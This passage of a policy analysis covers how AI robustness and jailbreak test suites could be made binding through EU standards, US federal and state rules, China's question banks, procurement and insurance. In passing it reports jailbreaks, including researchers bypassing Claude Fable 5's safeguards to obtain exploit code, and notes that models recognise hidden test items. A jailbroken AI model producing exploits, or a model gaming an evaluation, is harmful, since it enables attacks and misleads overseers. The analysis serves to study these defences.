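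Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure after the US government shut down access to the model, days after its launch, over an alleged cyber jailbreak.

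They propose that developers immediately narrow their non-disclosure agreements, publish their severity criteria, accept reports all year and share information about jailbreaks. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The researcher could publish after a limited period. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks, which none of the static suites measures.

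Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Its main features, a neutral intermediary, a limited period of secrecy and a published notice after the repair, would carry over well. The repair itself is less comparable, because a software patch can remove a particular bug, while a filter that blocks one jailbreak may miss a reworded version. The clearinghouse should therefore have someone attack the repaired system before it closes a report. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the centre, but it still depends on developers' cooperation.

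A clearinghouse would need specialists to judge dangerous answers, and people would try to steal its collection of working jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating developers to fund the rewards, which could give those developers influence over the grading. Gleave also has an interest in the outcome because he heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers.

### Secrecy against outside scrutiny

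Hidden tests are harder to game, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Outsiders found the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench, and OpenAI found that some of SWE-bench Verified's checks rejected correct solutions. A developer that fails a hidden test may not be able to tell whether the test was wrong, and a buyer can't tell whether it was too easy. AISI itself disclosed the setup error in Zero Energy, which outsiders could hardly have discovered.

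The maintainers can instead keep each item secret until they retire it, then release it. From the start, they could publish the method, the scoring software and some sample items, and let independent reviewers inspect the rest. They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden items, a short code that would later reveal any change to them. Items about weapons would have to stay private even after retirement, so independent review is most important for those.

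### A year of revisions

Suppose a maintenance body has 1,200 hidden test items for a common core that hospitals and other sectors share. It divides them into four blocks of 300 and replaces one block every quarter, so each item stays in use for a year.

| When | Task | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| January | Release the year's version, with its software and attack budgets | Which results count as current |
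| Every month | Review newly reported jailbreaks | Whether a serious one requires an immediate retest |
| Every quarter | Replace the oldest block and publish its harmless items | How to adjust scores for a change in difficulty |
| After each change to a model or its safeguards | Run the automated attacker and the hidden items | Whether the earlier pass still holds |
| June | Measure saturation and how often models recognise the items | Whether to add harder items or rewrite existing ones |
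| September | Compare new models' scores on published and hidden blocks | Whether old items have leaked into training |
| October to December | Hire experts to attack leading systems, and invite comments on a draft | Next year's attacks and pass marks |

The maintainers compare blocks by running the same five unchanged open-weight models on each. If these models average 88% on the retired block and 82% on its replacement, the new block is six points harder. It makes up a quarter of the test, so the overall score of an unchanged system should fall by about 1.5 points. A larger fall, if it exceeds the test's margin of error, suggests that the system has got worse.

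The September check is similar. Suppose a new model scores 94% on a published block and 86% on a hidden one that was equally hard for the five reference models. With 300 items in each block, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points, so a gap of eight suggests contamination. Detecting smaller leaks would require larger blocks.

Writing the items is probably the largest cost. If auditors reject 46% of drafts, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, the body needs about 2,200 drafts a year to get 1,200 usable items. A single hospital couldn't afford this, but many buyers and developers could share the cost. A regulator could also make updates compulsory, as China does for the question banks its developers use.

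The hospital would still have to maintain the medical additions. Its nurses would relabel cases whenever the triage rules changed and add recent visits every quarter, including extra cases from small groups such as patients over 80. If the vendor replaced the model, the hospital would keep using the old version until the new one had passed both the common core and the hospital's own tests.

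## Making the suite binding in the European Union

In the European Union, an obligation to take robustness tests would come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier AI. The Act requires robustness in general terms and leaves the technical details to European standards. By early December 2026, the standards bodies had not finished the robustness standard, and the EU had postponed the duties that the standard will support.

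### How a standard gets its legal effect

Since 1985, EU legislators have set essential requirements for products, which manufacturers can meet by following technical standards. The process starts when the European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a *standardisation request* to a recognised standards body. For the AI Act, it chose CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National members comment on each draft in a public *enquiry* and normally hold a formal vote before publication.

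A published standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission has checked it against the law and cited it in the Official Journal. From then on, a developer that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*. According to the Commission, public authorities then carry the burden of proving that the system breaks the law. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and an annex matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

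The standard remains voluntary, so the vendor of the hospital's triage assistant could run its own tests instead, but it would have to persuade an authority that those tests were good enough. Most vendors will probably prefer the standard, so any tests it contains would be nearly compulsory in practice.

### Articles 15 and 55

Article 15 applies to *high-risk* systems. These include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so it covers the hospital's assistant.

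Such systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Paragraph 4 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, in the system or in its surroundings. This requirement roughly corresponds to the distribution shift tests. Paragraph 5 covers attacks, including poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attempts to extract confidential information. It refers to "unauthorised third parties", and it is unclear whether this includes a patient who rewords symptoms to jump the queue, since patients are authorised to use the app.

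The Act sets no figure for an appropriate level. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but developers do not have to use them. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the developer tested the system. For most Annex III uses, including triage, the developer assesses its own compliance, unless other product law requires an outside body to do so.

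Article 55 applies to *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. Developers must evaluate such models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and conduct and document adversarial testing. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, point out that the law lists broad risks to assess but doesn't specify which technical evaluations would provide meaningful evidence about them.

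Both articles can apply to the same product. If the triage assistant runs on a large commercial model, the model's developer must comply with Article 55 and the assistant's vendor with Article 15.

### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. That month, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that they were likely to finish in 2026. In June 2025 the Commission revised its request and moved the deadline to August, which the bodies also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026.

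*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the two organizations adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. If a draft did well in its enquiry, the members would skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would be addressed in the next version. This saves time, but a serious flaw that a commenter finds in a test may remain in the first edition.

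The EU then postponed the duties, citing the missing standards as one of its reasons. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Sources disagree about when the EU adopted this regulation. The Parliament's research note gives 29 May 2026, perhaps because negotiators reached a political compromise that month. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, reports that Parliament and ministers formally adopted it in June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) quotes the official title, which is dated 8 July. That is the date to cite, because an EU regulation of this kind is dated by its signature. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force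 on 27 July.

The Commission had proposed starting the duties only when the standards were ready. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says the EU has only gained time. This criticism is fair for robustness testing, because the delay helps developers only if the committee uses it to finish the standard.

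### The robustness and cybersecurity drafts

Robustness originally shared a draft with accuracy, as Part 2 of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework". A comment period on this Part 2 closed on 6 January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), an entry from ISS, Serbia's standards body. JTC 21 has since rearranged the framework. Part 2 now covers transparency and Part 5 covers robustness, while StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists accuracy as Part 4. An entry in the *AI trustworthiness framework* pages of DIN, Germany's standards body, still gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes transparency.

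| Standard | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began in May 2026, publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency, formerly accuracy and robustness | German draft listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | German project began on 4 August 2026 |
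| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | German project began on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

Only the quality management standard is finished, and the Commission doesn't appear to have cited it yet. It covers how a company organises its work, so it would not include a robustness test even if cited.

The robustness part is unlikely to be ready by the end of 2026, though the committee can presumably reuse text from the old Part 2. The cybersecurity draft is scheduled to take 250 days from the start of its enquiry to publication. If the robustness part takes as long, its enquiry must begin by late March 2027 for the standard to appear by 2 December 2027. The Commission also needs time to review and cite the standard, and developers need time to run the tests.

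The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is much further along. It supports the paragraph of Article 15 on attacks. Its table of contents lists red-team exercises and tests for poisoning, adversarial attacks and leaks of confidential information. The adversarial section covers how to choose relevant attacks, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume the attacker knows, which are much the same decisions recorded in a threat model. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which suits altered images better than rewritten sentences, but its definition of direct prompt injection is broad enough to include many jailbreaks.

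The draft's clause on acceptance criteria is about a page long at most. That is too short to set numerical limits for every kind of attack and high-risk system, so the clause probably contains general rules that each developer applies. The draft has no normative references (other documents that its users must also follow), so it doesn't make any outside standard compulsory, not even ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a developer may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. All this suggests that the draft requires a process rather than a common test suite with pass marks.

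### Process or thresholds

A process standard has advantages because a factory camera and a triage assistant need different tests, and a success rate that looks demanding in 2027 may be too easy a year later. The draft gives a similar reason, that techniques are still evolving and are not equally mature for every type of system.

But a process lets each developer decide how strong an attacker to test against, and many developers will also judge their own results. A vendor could run only a ready-made attack, such as the template that never worked on GPT-5 Mini, document the test thoroughly and report perfect resistance, even if an adaptive attacker would usually succeed.

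The two standards could prevent this without setting one pass mark for every sector. They could require tests in which an adaptive attacker gets a minimum number of attempts, and leave limits on acceptable harm to standards for medicine or transport. The Commission's request already allows for sector-specific specifications, so this would not need a new law.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

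For general-purpose models, no harmonised standard exists for the standardised protocols in Article 55. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one, according to the European Parliament's research note. The Commission instead points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

The Code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that companies must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the Code commit to state-of-the-art evaluations, using methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and other adversarial testing. They must try to draw out a model's capabilities as fully as a realistic attacker could. Their safeguards must also withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks or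 further training that removes them. In most cases, independent evaluators must also assess the model.

The Code doesn't prescribe a benchmark, a number of attack attempts or a maximum success rate. Each company defines its own criteria for acceptable risk. As pass marks, these criteria are closer to the capability thresholds in companies' own safety policies than to FAR.AI's common floor.

Emmerson and colleagues built a dashboard that shows how much results depend on such choices. They sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and ran them on 18 models. Each item appeared in four altered versions and in a simulated agent task. When they scored each item by its worst result instead of its average, models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the lowest of several varying scores is below their average. In a blind check, 83%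 of the sampled alterations kept the original harm, so some low scores may come from altered prompts that tested something else.

Users of the dashboard can also decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. If $s$ is the safety score and $c$ the capability score, both out of 100, the combined score is

$$\text{score}(w)=s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w},$$

where $w$ is the weight on capability. Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 70, and another has 60 and 40. With $w=0$ the first model leads by 80 to 60. With $w=0.5$ the second leads by 60 to 49. A regulator could defend either ranking, since a capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail, but Article 55 doesn't say which to use. Emmerson and colleagues don't present their scores as a measure of legal compliance.

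The Code also has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. It is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity. Under Article 55, a developer may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A developer that doesn't sign must still do adversarial testing and show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

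The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendment also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

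The AI Office's power to evaluate models could partly make up for the missing standard. The Office could run the same adaptive attacks on every large model, whatever tests the developers had chosen. If it published its protocol, developers would have good reason to run the attacks themselves first, and the protocol could become a common suite before any standards body approved it. A developer could still argue in court that a low score on an unofficial test doesn't prove a breach of Article 55.

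### Who writes the standards and who can read them

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. In an earlier exchange with the European Commission (2025), the group said it had identified 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society.

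The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working papers, and improve the balance of interests. It argued that people should be able to see who writes harmonised standards, partly because the EU's Court of Justice had treated them as part of EU law in a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*.

It is reasonable to worry about industry influence on a robustness standard. A company whose model does badly against adaptive attackers has a reason to argue for a fixed list of attacks, or for a process with no pass mark. But a count of participants doesn't show who shaped which clause. Companies also employ many of the people who know how to break models, including several of the researchers who defeated the twelve published defences. Excluding them would probably produce weaker tests, so disclosure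 of interests is a better remedy.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. It can monitor the work and refuse to cite a standard, but it cannot dictate technical content. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers and advisers but do not help draft the standards. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and the Commission will assess the final versions with its own experts. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they involve small companies and civil society. The Commission had also told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, which lends some support to the complaint about transparency.

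CEN and CENELEC defend their process too. They say that JTC 21 has the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, that any interested party can comment during an enquiry, and that the shortened procedure is exceptional and temporary. An open enquiry is a safeguard, but a small civil society group may lack the staff to review several long technical drafts within a few months. Lithuania's enquiry on the cybersecurity draft, for example, lasted from 15 May to 14 July 2026.

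Another dispute concerns price. Standards bodies sell their documents, and the free sample of prEN 18282 ends before the clauses on testing and acceptance criteria, so researchers or patients who want to know what a high-risk system must withstand may have to buy the draft. Standards bodies say sales pay for their work, though the Commission already funds part of the work on AI Act standards through grants. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that an overriding public interest justified releasing several harmonised standards on toy safety. Those standards were already in legal use, so the judgment doesn't settle whether drafts should be free.

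The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and would review the substance of each standard before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made several non-binding suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request two days later.

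The committee could publish its members' affiliations, the attacker's minimum strength and the rules for passing without revealing any hidden test items. Outsiders could then point out a weak attack budget in time for the committee to correct it before the standard took effect.

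## Making the suite binding in the United States, in China and through buyers

The United States has no general federal law that requires robustness tests. Developers there work under voluntary agreements, state disclosure laws and consumer protection law. China has set numerical pass marks, but mainly for the content of a model's answers. Buyers in any country can require robustness tests in their contracts if they have enough bargaining power.

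### Federal tests of hacking ability

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The agencies finished the tests by early August, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

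The federal tests measure what a model could do in an attack on other systems, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. They therefore measure capability rather than robustness. They would flag a model that is an expert hacker but refuses every unauthorised request, however an attacker disguises it, and might ignore a far less robust model that is a mediocre hacker and whose safeguards fail at the first role-play prompt.

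Outsiders can't tell what counts as a bad result. Axios reports that the White House decided to share the framework only with participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026) and that the threshold for covered models is classified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). CADE reports that nobody outside the process knows what would follow if a model proved especially dangerous (*White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Secrecy is reasonable for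 the hacking tasks, but harder to justify for the reporting rules and the consequences of a bad result.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, and officials weren't blocking releases under the model-sharing agreements that preceded it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. However, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the order sets up a substantial system for reviewing models. TechTarget suggests that companies with government contracts may unofficially be required to take part.

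A second voluntary agreement comes closer to covering robustness. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page accord with the president (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, companies should monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess them, and report to an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. It also names no test, so an auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as designed without trying an adaptive attack on them.

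NIST's taxonomy of attacks is also voluntary. A contract or law could use it to specify which attacks a developer must cover, but would have to add the attacker's budget, the scoring rule and a pass mark.

### A model taken offline without an agreed test

Ten days after the order ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the government's action to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Ma (2026) cites a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the findings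 and said the research wasn't intended for offensive use. The NSA was among the users affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), and about 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government's AI testing centre tested both the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report the same sequence for Reuters.

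The penalty was severe, but no published test defined the failure. Anthropic found that eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the rival GPT-5.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the controls withheld little from attackers. Other developers also couldn't tell from the case which jailbreaks would shut them out of their market.

Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic's early version has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score four things: how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The total sets a minimum level, which assessors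 may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0, regardless of the other three criteria.

For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner detects that flaw. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would probably get CJS-0 too. The scale needs outside review because it would have cleared its own author's product. But governments need something like it to act on jailbreaks predictably, and it would add severity grades to robustness suites, most of which only count successful attacks.

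### State laws and claims about safeguards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The passage METR quotes covers how a developer defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them. The developer chooses both the tests and the thresholds. If it breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to \$1 million per violation. The penalty makes voluntary commitments enforceable but also gives cautious companies a reason to commit to little.

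New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on developers' own published safety plans. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law sets a common robustness test. Their future depends partly on Congress, where a bipartisan discussion draft would temporarily override certain state AI laws, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted in June.

Consumer protection law can apply to AI developers even without an AI statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that attackers couldn't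 trick its system with a photo or video. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector's developer had tuned it for academic writing and independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, so the advertised accuracy did not hold under a distribution shift.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry shows how the law could apply to robustness claims, though it doesn't establish that either company misled anyone. If the vendor of the hospital's triage assistant advertises that the product "resists prompt injection", the FTC can ask what tests support the claim. A common suite would give honest vendors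 a recognised basis for such claims and make it easier to show that testing with one fixed template wasn't enough.

FTC enforcement has limits because the agency usually acts after a product is on sale, and its first case against a company normally ends in an order about future conduct rather than a fine. A company can also avoid making a false claim by saying nothing about robustness, although the FTC could still argue that very weak safeguards are unfair if they cause substantial harm that consumers can't avoid.

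### China's question banks

China requires providers of generative AI services that can influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out how to do it in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, links this document to the assessment under Article 17 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes it as recommended, but it is meant to support the filing process through which the authorities oversee these services.

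The full text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), gives the following figures.

| Test | Question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | At least 2,000, covering 31 risks | At least 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for software checks | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk, in both checks |
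| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

Providers should update the banks at least once a month. The 90% mark is in the body of the standard, while the bank sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. The separate limit on wrongful refusals is a strength, since several Western jailbreak suites have none.

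The 31 risks include subversion of state power, discrimination, breaches of business ethics and invasions of privacy. None is specifically about weapons or cyberattacks, although terrorism is on the list and TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to both dangers. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the others, but the 90% mark applies to the whole sample. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could answer every question on three of the 50-question risks unsafely and the rest safely, and still score 92.5%.

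The standard's tests cover robustness much less thoroughly than content. Providers must monitor inputs for injection and adversarial attacks, but assessors check this by reading documents and logs, without launching an attack. They check the same way that providers look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. A provider could add jailbreaks to its question bank, but the standard sets no minimum number and doesn't require testing against an attacker who adapts. The clauses closest to distribution shift require question banks to cover every language and media type the service supports, and require providers to reassess a model after important updates. They don't require a separate score for each language, so a weakness in one could go unnoticed.

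TC260-003 limited how many attempts an attacker could make by requiring providers to take measures, such as suspension, against users who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard keeps this safeguard but lets each provider choose the thresholds.

Under TC260-003, the provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency, and submits the report when it files the service with the authorities. Senior managers must sign an in-house report. A failed item doesn't automatically block the service. The provider must explain the failure, and can show that another measure works equally well or describe a plan to meet the requirement. The report then concludes that the provider meets the requirements "partially", but TC260-003 doesn't state what the authorities must do next. According to a note in the English translation of the 2025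 standard, it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

China therefore has a common protocol with pass marks but no common set of test items. Each provider builds its own question bank, so a model tested on easy questions could score 95% while a more robust model scored 88% on harder ones.

### Company policies, contracts, insurance and certificates

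Twelve developers had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state when the company would halt a deployment, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests. Most rely on qualitative judgments, though xAI and Magic emphasise numerical benchmarks. All twelve also explain how the company may update its policy, so each developer can change the standard it has to meet. Where no law like SB 53 applies, the main penalty for breaking a policy is public criticism.

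Buyers can set more specific requirements. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI proposes that governments require its minimal standard in public procurement. They could also use it to direct limited testing budgets to the weakest models and domains. A procurement rule needs no new AI law, and a seller whose model fails doesn't get the contract.

The hospital could require its vendor to have an independent laboratory test how often simulated patients can jump the queue. The contract could also let the hospital suspend the triage assistant if it fails that test or a later retest. One hospital may be too small a customer to insist on these terms, but a national health service or a group of hospitals could. Procurement has less effect on misuse by outsiders, because a developer can decline the contract and keep selling a weak model to everyone else.

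Insurers could apply pressure through premiums. If an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a \$5 million loss, the expected annual loss is \$100,000. If agents that pass a robustness test have half that risk, an insurer could take up to \$50,000 off the premium, which might pay for the test. The insurer would need evidence that the test predicts losses, and there is little claims history. One jailbreak could also work against thousands of customers that share a model, so their claims could arrive at once. An insurer might exclude such losses, which would leave developers with no discount to earn.

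A certificate from an accredited body would spare each buyer from repeating the tests. Buyers would still need to check what it covers, because a certificate for an AI management system, such as one issued under ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company organises its work rather than how robust its models are. A certificate of robustness would have to state the tested version of the model and its filters, the attacker's budget and an expiry date.

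| Route | Who runs the tests | What they contain | Pass mark | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | Government agencies, with willing developers | Classified tests of hacking ability | Classified threshold for extra review | Not public |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Whatever its framework promises | The developer's own thresholds | Civil penalty for breaking the framework |
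| US consumer protection | The company, before making a claim | Evidence for that claim | A reasonable basis for it | Order about future conduct |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | The provider or an outside agency | Mostly questions about content | 90% safe answers, with limits on refusals | Left to the authorities |
| Company policies | Mostly the developer | Mostly capability tests | The developer's own | Delay or halt, if the company keeps its word |
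| Procurement | Whoever the contract names | Whatever the contract names | Set by the buyer | No contract, or suspension |
| Insurance | A tester the insurer accepts | Set by the insurer | Set by the insurer | Higher premium or no cover |
| Certification | An accredited body | Set by the scheme | Set by the scheme | No certificate |

### Should a common suite be mandatory?

The main argument for a mandatory suite is that attackers choose the weakest model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try others. FAR.AI estimates that the cheapest jailbreak costs \$58 on one model and over \$14,000 on another, so an attacker who can use either would pay \$58. Doubling the cost of jailbreaking the stronger model wouldn't change that, but raising the weaker model to the stronger one's current level would multiply the attacker's cost by about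 240. Voluntary tests can't guarantee that improvement, because the developers with the weakest safeguards have the most reason not to take part.

A national rule can't reach every model. Attackers can use a service based abroad or download an open-weight model and remove its filters. The rule would still help if the models out of its reach were less capable, because attackers would then get less useful answers. Anthropic's severity scale accounts for this by comparing each jailbreak with the tools already available. One careless developer therefore affects the others, because once a capability is available from a poorly protected model, jailbreaks that extract it from better-protected models drop to CJS-0.

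One objection to a mandatory suite is that a pass creates false assurance. The public might take an official pass as proof of safety, and a developer might stop looking for weaknesses after receiving one. A regulator could address this by publishing a failure as a finding that the model is weak, but a pass only as "no successful attack in 40 expert hours", with the date and version. Developers also make reassuring claims when there is no official test, and a common suite would at least give outsiders something to check those claims against.

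The cost to small developers is a more serious objection. A large company could easily afford \$8,000 for a 40-hour expert attack, but a five-person firm that released a new version every month would pay \$96,000 a year, about as much as another employee. Rules that only large companies see make the disadvantage worse. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the private federal framework. For developers of open-weight models, a minimum standard that only filtered services can meet might also amount to a ban on releasing their models.

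A legislator can reduce these costs by requiring the attack tests only for models above a capability threshold, and by having a public institute run the common core for free. A small firm that builds on a large commercial model could reuse the developer's results and test only what it added. For open-weight models, the test should measure how much a model with its safeguards bypassed adds to what attackers can already get. The developer should be free to release the model if it adds little. If it adds a great deal, the developer's inability to keep filters in place is a reason for concern rather than grounds for an exemption.

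Critics can also argue that a law would freeze weak methods, and China's figures give this some support. The bank sizes, sample sizes and pass marks in the table are the same in the 2025 standard as in the February 2024 document, although models and attacks changed greatly in between. The monthly updates renew the questions but don't add an adaptive attacker. A law can avoid this by naming the developers it covers, requiring an adaptive attacker and making results public, while a maintenance body revises the attacks and budgets every year.

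Public buyers, such as a health service, could try such a suite before a legislature adopts it. If the tests were too weak or failed good products, the buyer could correct them in its next contract, while a mistake in a statute might last for years.
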